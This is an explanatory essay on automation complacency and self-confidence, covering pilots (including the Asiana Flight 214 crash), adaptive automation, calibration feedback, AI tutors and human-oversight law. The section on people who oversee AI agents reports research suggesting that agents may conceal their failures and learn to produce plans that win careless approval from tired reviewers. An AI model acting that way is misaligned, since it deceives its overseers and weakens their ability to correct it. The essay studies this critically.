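In the workplace studies that Stajkovic and Luthans pooled, self-efficacy accounted for about 14% of the variation in performance. A questionnaire is unlikely to predict monitoring a week later almost perfectly, especially when the two groups had just done equally well on a similar task. The analysis may contain a mistake. Prinzel also doesn't make clear whether each person worked under both kinds of reliability or only one.

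Another problem is that Prinzel matched the groups only on a task in which people had nothing else to do. The confident participants may have been better at doing several things at once, or more determined to do well. With only 30 people, such differences could easily arise by chance. A stronger experiment would give randomly chosen people false feedback on the vigilance task, to make some more confident without making them more skilled, and then test their monitoring.

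It is also uncertain why the low group monitored poorly. Prinzel assumed that people who doubt themselves trust the automation more and therefore check it less, but he did not measure trust. Bandura's theory suggests that they would make less effort. These explanations have different remedies, since a warning that the automation is unreliable might help people who trust it too much but discourage people who already expect to fail.

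Prinzel found no significant change in any measure across the four sessions, which gives no support to the idea that low confidence makes monitoring steadily worse. However, participants spent only two hours on the tasks, so a slower change is still possible. Parasuraman found that complacency appears within 20 minutes, which could help explain Prinzel's result, because any early decline would have happened within the first session.

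### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

Accident investigators often can't find out how confident a crew was. In 1987 an airliner crashed just after taking off from Detroit, killing 154 people. The crew had not used the checklist that would have shown the wings' flaps and slats were not extended, and the take-off warning system failed. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. But pilots also skip checklists when they are rushed or distracted.

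More is known about the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, because they survived. Their Boeing 777 struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The NTSB interviewed the pilots.

The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777. He had almost 9,700 flying hours but only 33 in this type of aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. The captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that shows pilots the right descent path to the runway, was out of service, so the trainee had to make a visual approach, judging the descent largely by looking outside. According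 to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, he had made a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope only in a simulator.

A pilot of the Asiana flight that crashed at SFO told investigators that he had been "very concerned" about his ability to make a visual approach. KQED's *Asiana Pilot Was 'Very Concerned' About Landing at SFO Before Crash* quotes the interview summary, in which he explained that he felt unable to say he couldn't make one because other pilots were doing so. He was most worried about controlling the descent, and said he had also not been confident in his understanding of the 777's automatic flight system.

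An air traffic controller told the crew to keep their speed at 180 knots until they were 5 nautical miles from the runway. They descended too slowly and were about 400 feet too high at that point. The trainee then chose an autopilot setting to bring the aircraft down faster. But he had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began a climb.

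He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This changed the mode of the autothrottle, which can adjust engine thrust to hold a chosen speed. In the new mode it left the levers where they were and no longer controlled the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. A case study by Albright reproduces the NTSB's detailed account of what followed:

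| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | The trainee switches off the autopilot. About four seconds later, the autothrottle stops controlling speed |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed is right, but the descent is too fast and the engines are idling. The crew should abandon the landing |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Lights beside the runway indicate that the aircraft is slightly low |
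| 19 | 219 | 122 | The lights indicate that it is far too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | A caution alert sounds. After this, the aircraft probably can't climb away in time |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor adds thrust |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | The speed reaches its lowest point |

The crew acted about 28 seconds after they should have abandoned the landing and about four seconds after their last good chance to do so.

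According to the NTSB, the accident happened because the crew mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and the crew failed to monitor the speed and abandoned the landing too late. The NTSB also listed five contributing factors: complicated automation that Boeing and the airline had explained poorly, nonstandard communication, inadequate training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. It did not cite low confidence as a cause or a contributing factor.

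### What the pilot's doubts can explain

The trainee's low confidence is well documented, though he described it only after the crash. Its effect on his flying is harder to show. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), which reports a talk by investigators William Bramble and Roger Cox, lists unspoken apprehension about the visual approach among the influences on the crew's performance that interviews revealed. If the trainee had admitted his doubts, the instructor might have watched him more closely or taken over sooner. This is a reasonable inference, but it depends on how the instructor would have responded.

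Fear of failure may also have influenced the trainee near the end. He recalled thinking that if all four lights turned red, showing that he was far too low, he would fail the training flight and be embarrassed. He raised the nose to avoid this, which also slowed the aircraft because the engines were idling. But any pilot who was getting too low might have done the same, particularly one who thought the autothrottle would maintain the speed.

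The decision to abandon the landing also depended on the other pilot. The trainee said he thought the instructor had the authority to make it. According to Bramble, each pilot believed the other was responsible, possibly because the airline's policies were inconsistent. A confident trainee might have abandoned the landing anyway. But the NTSB noted that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, so even pilots with no special reason to doubt themselves commonly continue.

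Low confidence is a weaker explanation for the pilots' failure to monitor speed. Bramble said the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the trainee took at least 24. The instructor had been a 777 captain for more than five years. Both pilots thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they had little reason to watch it closely. The trainee also believed the autothrottle would always prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly. Some of the airline's instructors misunderstood the system too, which suggests that poor training contributed more than the trainee's self-doubt.

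The trainee's doubts about himself were also fairly accurate. The NTSB concluded that he was experienced but lacked critical flying skills. Making him more confident without teaching him to control the descent would not have made the approach safer and might have made him less likely to ask for help. His more dangerous misjudgement was about the machine, since he relied on a protection that wasn't available in that mode.

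Asiana's automation policy probably contributed to the trainee's lack of skill. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concluded that the airline emphasized full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on normal flights. Pilots usually left the autopilot on until they reached 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more during training. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) therefore asked the airline to allow more manual flying. By this reasoning, more practice would probably have helped by improving his skill, even if his confidence had stayed the same.

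Evidence from other Asiana pilots links low confidence more strongly to lack of practice. One instructor told the NTSB that pilots flew manual approaches without a glideslope well in simulators but avoided them on real flights because they lacked confidence and feared making mistakes. If he was right, these pilots missed practice on real flights because they doubted a skill they had already shown in simulators.

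But pilots did not always have a choice. One co-pilot said captains had told him to make instrument landings, and that he had never landed manually with passengers on board. A former Asiana pilot said the airline's pilots rarely had permission to practise visual approaches. Self-doubt and company policy would both reduce manual flying, and it is unclear from the interviews which mattered more. Asiana told the hearing that its pilots were well qualified to land with or without automated help.

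### People who oversee AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little human direction. Their users often supervise them as well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them.

One argument is that agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can review them. Agents also keep asking for permission, and people tire of reading the requests and begin to approve them automatically. Meanwhile, users hand over the work that would have kept their skills sharp, so they become less able to judge what the agent is doing, and their approvals become a less reliable sign of how well it is doing. Developers who train agents on those approvals may reward plans for looking good to a tired reader.

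The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws together other people's research and presents no new experiment. Some steps in its argument are supported by evidence from people who oversee agents. In a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, experienced software developers took shortcuts such as trusting an agent's plan to show what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but could let errors through, and using them does not show that the developers' abilities had declined. Mitchell and colleagues rely more on companies' documents and users' own accounts for the claim that people tire of approving requests.

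The evidence that using AI erodes skill mostly comes from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, in which lost attention is a more likely explanation than lost skill, and the study of radiotherapy staff, which relied mainly on self-reports. They also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with AI showed less brain connectivity. These people may have been thinking less about the essay, but that doesn't show they would be worse at supervising an agent.

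The older complacency experiments support a narrower version of the argument. People can monitor automation badly within 20 minutes, long before their skills have time to fade. A programmer could therefore miss an agent's mistake even if they still have the skill to recognize it.

Poor oversight could plausibly spoil an agent's training, though this is a conjecture. Suppose an agent produces 100 plans, of which 10 are faulty, and overseers approve all the good ones. An alert overseer rejects 8 of the faulty plans, so 2 of the 92 approved plans are faulty. A tired overseer rejects only 2, so 8 of the 98 approved plans are faulty. A developer who treats approval as success would therefore reward four times as many faulty plans when the overseer is tired.

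For a feedback loop to develop, the agent must also learn to produce plans that encourage careless approval. Mitchell and colleagues point to findings that people prefer and trust AI models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal their failures. These findings make the loop more plausible but don't show that it happens. Developers could interrupt it by checking approvals against independent evidence. Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers' move towards AI-generated feedback weakens human correction, but it would also reduce the influence of tired people's approvals on training.

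They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorize while it works. This is a good reason to expect oversight to be harder, but not that people can't get better at it. Thackray and Touchstone's participants responded faster to the second failure. Prinzel's participants showed no such improvement over four sessions, perhaps because they had other tasks, as many people who supervise agents do.

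Mitchell and colleagues discuss skill, attention and trust in the machine, but their argument doesn't depend on how confident overseers are in themselves. If Prinzel's results apply to programmers who oversee coding agents, those who doubt their ability would miss more of an agent's mistakes, and very confident ones would try to do too much themselves. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an agent's code and asking programmers beforehand how many they expect to catch.

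## What keeps skill and confidence in line

A good remedy would preserve people's ability to work without automation and make their confidence more accurate, but many remedies do only one. An airline that reassures a rusty pilot may only make the pilot more willing to take over an aircraft they can't control well. A surprise test without the autopilot would show the pilot the problem, but the pilot would still need training to fix it.

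### Practising by hand

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the current US advice on manual practice in *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular that airlines don't have to follow. The FAA thinks pilots should be able to fly a whole flight by hand if necessary. It encourages airlines to let them fly entire departures and arrivals manually from time to time, with the captain deciding when the weather, traffic and crew's experience allow it. It advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

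The FAA wants pilots to practise with different combinations of autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director, which could improve confidence as well as skill. Most of the pilots in Gillen's study practised often but still overestimated their basic instrument flying, perhaps because they usually left the flight director on. The FAA also recommends some unexpected tasks in simulator sessions, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that passing them may reveal little. It suggests, for example, a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

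The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also non-binding, encourages manual flying but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it with passengers on board. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

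Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. All the European airlines said they used both simulators and normal flights to practise manual flying. Worldwide, 17% of airlines (about four) used only simulators, and 30% of respondents admitted they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents also wrote that many airlines discourage or ban manual flying on normal flights, and that less experienced pilots practise it less than others.

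Some pilots avoid practicing manual flying because airlines record flight data and flag large deviations. EASA recommends using this monitoring to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise, which is sensible but could add to pilots' fear of being flagged. Airlines could instead show pilots their own data privately. Pilots may need this feedback, because a flight can end well despite poor technique. At one airline, 25% to 30% of pilots made large rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, often with landings that no one would flag as bad. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey, argues that real flights build confidence in a way that simulators can't. That may be true, but pilots' confidence will be accurate only if they find out how well they flew.

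### How much practice is enough?

Nobody has established how much practice is enough. *Flying the Needles* linked recent practice to more precise flying but did not identify a minimum number of hours.

Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, compared 24 airline pilots in simulators. Eight had flown recently enough to meet US requirements, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the flight computer and automatic systems work seemed to fade more than other knowledge. Skills such as gathering and combining information also seemed more vulnerable than planning or communication. If so, pilots need to practise using the automation as well as flying without it. But the groups were small, and time away did not fully explain the differences between pilots. The study also compared flying with not flying at all,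 so it can't show how much manual practice a working pilot needs. The researchers suggest continual reinforcement and training in self-assessment.

Some have tried to calculate the interval. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses an exponential curve:

skill after t months = starting skill × e^(−λt)

The constant λ sets how fast the skill fades. If the pilot should practise before dropping below 80% of the starting level, the longest acceptable gap is 0.223/λ months. That is about eight and a half months for a skill that loses 10% in four months (λ ≈ 0.026), but only about two and a half months for one that loses 30% in the same time (λ ≈ 0.089). The acceptable gap therefore depends almost entirely on λ, which researchers haven't measured well. Leonidov attributes the 30% figure to Casner's study, but Casner and colleagues tested each pilot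 only once and so could not measure a decline. The FAA's reluctance to set a quota seems right for now.

### Handing the task back for a while

In adaptive automation, the system can return a task to the pilot for a time and then take it over again, so pilots don't have to decide for themselves when to practise.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, first checked whether such switching did any harm. They gave 24 young adults the three tasks later used in the complacency experiments: tracking a target, watching gauges and managing fuel. Eighteen of them did everything by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, and then did everything by hand again. They repeated this four times, while the other six never had automation. Automating one task helped people do the others, but the benefit shrank with practice. They did not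 perform significantly worse when they returned to manual control. This is mildly reassuring, but ten minutes is too short for much skill to fade.

The 1992 report also described a harder test, in which automation monitored the gauges for 100 minutes and then shut off for the last 20. People who had used automation of constant reliability detected more malfunctions after the shutdown than before, but fewer than people whose automation had varied in reliability. The two groups had done equally well by hand during training. A person's unaided performance can therefore suffer after less than two hours of using automation, probably because habits of attention persist. Temporarily returning people to manual control is a more practical way to prevent this than making the automation less consistent.

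Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested that option in 1996. Participants did the same tasks in three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the gauges and sometimes missed a malfunction. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, people took over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The remaining participants never took over. In the first 40 minutes, all participants detected few of the malfunctions that the automation missed. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over detected significantly more of them, even though the automation was back on.

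A short spell of manual work can therefore reduce complacency, though it is less clear why. People may have remembered what a malfunction looked like, or realised how often one occurred. The experiment covered only 90 minutes, so it doesn't show that such spells would preserve a skill over years.

Later researchers tried to choose the best moment for a switch. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, recorded the brain activity of students and calculated how engaged they were:

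engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Alpha, beta and theta are the strengths of brain waves in three frequency ranges. Every two seconds, the system updated a figure calculated from these strengths and used it to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic control. For half of the 40 students, their own brain activity controlled the switching. The others received the same schedule of switches regardless of their own brain activity.

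The two groups performed about equally well. Students who were prone to complacency understood the situation better when the switching followed their own brain activity. These results are consistent with the 1996 experiment, because both groups had periods of manual control. They suggest that the exact timing of those periods made little difference to performance.

In a second experiment, students could press a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. They managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than students who got the same switches to automation without having to choose them. Leaving the choice to a busy operator therefore adds to the operator's work.

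All these experiments measured how well people performed the task and monitored the automation, but not how well they expected to perform without it. In Gao and Lee's model, people learn about their own ability when they have manual control, so manual control should also correct their confidence. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict their manual performance before and after each period of manual control.

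### Feedback on one's own accuracy

A more direct way to correct confidence is to tell people how often they are right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, studied this in three online experiments. Participants read eight facts about a person, including age, education and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated how sure they were of each answer, from 50% to 100%.

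The researchers grouped each participant's answers by confidence and calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If someone is 90% sure of ten answers and gets seven right, and is 60% sure of another ten and gets six right, their calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A perfect score of zero doesn't mean that a person can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores zero, but their ratings are no help in deciding when to follow the AI.

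In the first experiment, 94 people made decisions with advice from an AI. Those with larger calibration errors more often made the wrong final decision, both when the AI was right (a correlation of .40) and when it was wrong (.34). This may partly reflect ability, since people who are bad at the task will be wrong more often whatever the AI suggests.

The second experiment compared three ways of improving calibration with no intervention. None of its 241 participants had AI advice.

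| Method | What people did | Accuracy | Calibration | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Gave reasons why their answer might be wrong | Improved | Improved | Felt complicated and mentally demanding |
| Bet | Staked coins on their answers | Improved | No significant change | Needs a suitable reward |
| Feedback | Did 20 extra cases and saw the right answers and a summary of their calibration | Improved | Improved | Takes time and needs cases with known answers |

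Confidence was least accurate among people who had no help with calibration. Yet they thought their confidence was more appropriate than people who had considered the opposite answer or received feedback thought theirs was. Asking people whether they are overconfident is therefore a poor way to find out who needs help.

Ma's group chose feedback for the third experiment, in which 117 people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who had received feedback were better calibrated and gave more accurate final answers than those who hadn't. They rejected correct advice less often, but when the AI was wrong, they were no less likely to be wrong too.

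Better calibration may not have caused this improvement. The feedback group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice did not raise its accuracy significantly. The group had also practised on 20 extra cases with the answers shown, which is ordinary training in the task. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the feedback group's final answers were not significantly more accurate than the other group's. The session improved unaided performance and calibration, so it passes both tests for a remedy, but the evidence that it helped people choose between their own answer and the AI's is much weaker.

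Better-calibrated people also more often followed whichever answer came with more confidence, theirs or the AI's. This rule is reasonable but fails when the AI's confidence is misleading. The researchers had chosen 20 cases so that the AI was right in nine of the ten where its confidence was high and six of the ten where it was low. Its confidence was therefore misleading in seven cases, since it was wrong with high confidence in one and right with low confidence in six. The feedback group made more errors than the other group in these cases and fewer in the rest. Ma's group suggests also teaching people what kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

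Newer work suggests that feedback should continue while people use the AI. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence moves towards an AI's. They had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again. People were right about 64% of the time without help, while the AI's average confidence was about 80%. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of .17), but this link was gone in the second and third stages. Most people were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. Among those who learned immediately whether each answer was right, confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's in the last stage than in the first.

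*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes changing people's self-confidence to stop them relying on AI too much or too little. This could make people judge their own skill less accurately. If a system made a doctor less confident whenever the AI was probably right, the doctor might make better decisions with the AI but end up underestimating their own skill. The aim should be for confidence to match the doctor's real accuracy, even if a distorted belief would produce better decisions that day.

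### Tools that leave people some of the work

How a tool gives help can determine whether people learn from it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the best evidence, a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some students practised maths in the ordinary way, some with a largely unrestricted chatbot that could give them answers, and others with an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem themselves.

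Students who practised with the chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who practised without AI, and those who used the tutor scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group's scores did not differ significantly from those of the students who had practised without AI.

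Students who had used the chatbot did worse in the exam, but in Bastani's survey they did not think they had done worse or learned less. Their high practice scores may have misled them. The tutor avoided the loss of skill but did not improve unaided performance, despite large gains in practice.

In Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial with programmers, the group that had used an unrestricted assistant also did worse when tested without AI. The trial had no guided version of the assistant, so it supports the finding of harm but doesn't show whether guidance helps.

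People can sometimes learn even from a tool that supplies answers. Tsipursky also describes a study of 5,172 customer support workers whose AI assistant suggested replies. They resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers improved more. During outages, workers who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement. Tsipursky suggests that they learned by revising the replies and seeing how customers responded, whereas a student can copy a solution without learning how it works. This is plausible, but neither study isolated that cause, and the outages were not a planned test of skill.

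Adding explanations to an AI's answers seems less promising. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction, while the AI was right about 76% of the time. Then seeing an explanation raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, which makes overconfidence more likely. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

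### What the law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and much of the AI in medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

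These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" amendments, proposed in November 2025, move the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and the second to 2 August 2028.

The Act does not require anyone to test how overseers perform without the system or to compare their confidence with their results. An employer could decide that such tests are the best evidence of competence, or it could rely on a course about how the software works. A recruiter might pass that course and still be unable to judge applicants without the software's ranking.

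Aviation rules come closer to requiring an unaided test. US airlines must train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including stall recovery, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and a take-off with a simulated engine failure. But the FAA counts flying as manual even when some automatic systems are on, so pilots may still have automated help during a manual exercise. According to Leonidov, the rules don't require regular manual practice between the annual checks, and those checks don't consistently assess manual flying separately from the use of automation.

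### When practice costs more than it saves

Manual practice has drawbacks because automation often does the job better. EASA credits automation with making flights more precise and leaving crews more attention for monitoring. Practicing in a simulator avoids the risk to passengers but takes pilots away from their normal work.

A rough calculation can show whether practice on real cases is worthwhile:

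extra errors from practice = cases done by hand × (accuracy with the machine − accuracy alone)

errors avoided in failures = cases during failures × (accuracy alone with practice − accuracy alone without it)

In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 cases a year, a doctor is right 90% of the time with AI and 80% without it. Doing 50 cases by hand for practice would add 50 × 0.10 = 5 errors. Suppose the AI is unavailable for 20 cases, and the doctor's accuracy in those cases would fall from 80% to 60% without practice. Practice would then prevent 20 × 0.20 = 4 errors, so it would cause one more error a year than it prevents.

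The answer changes if errors during failures are more serious, as they usually are when an autopilot disconnects in bad weather, or if the doctor needs the same skill to notice the AI's mistakes in the other cases. The clinic could avoid the five extra errors by having the doctor practise on old cases with known results. This would require only time, and it would also give the doctor the feedback needed to correct their confidence.

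Some skills aren't worth this effort. Accountants who have forgotten how to do a routine calculation can usually look it up, and a short delay may do little harm. People may also need a skill less as technology improves, as with open surgery. Letting a skill go is reasonable when failures are rare or mild, when there is time to get help, and when nobody needs the skill to check the machine. Hand-flying doesn't meet these conditions, because a crew can't wait for another pilot to arrive. Neither do the skills for checking an AI's code, at least while people are responsible for finding its mistakes.

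An organisation that lets its staff lose a skill should stop relying on them as a backup. If a hospital decides that its staff no longer need to plan radiation treatment by hand, it should tell them and arrange another backup, such as a second system or an agreement with a hospital that still has trained planners. Otherwise, staff may keep their old confidence and try to plan treatment by hand when the software fails.
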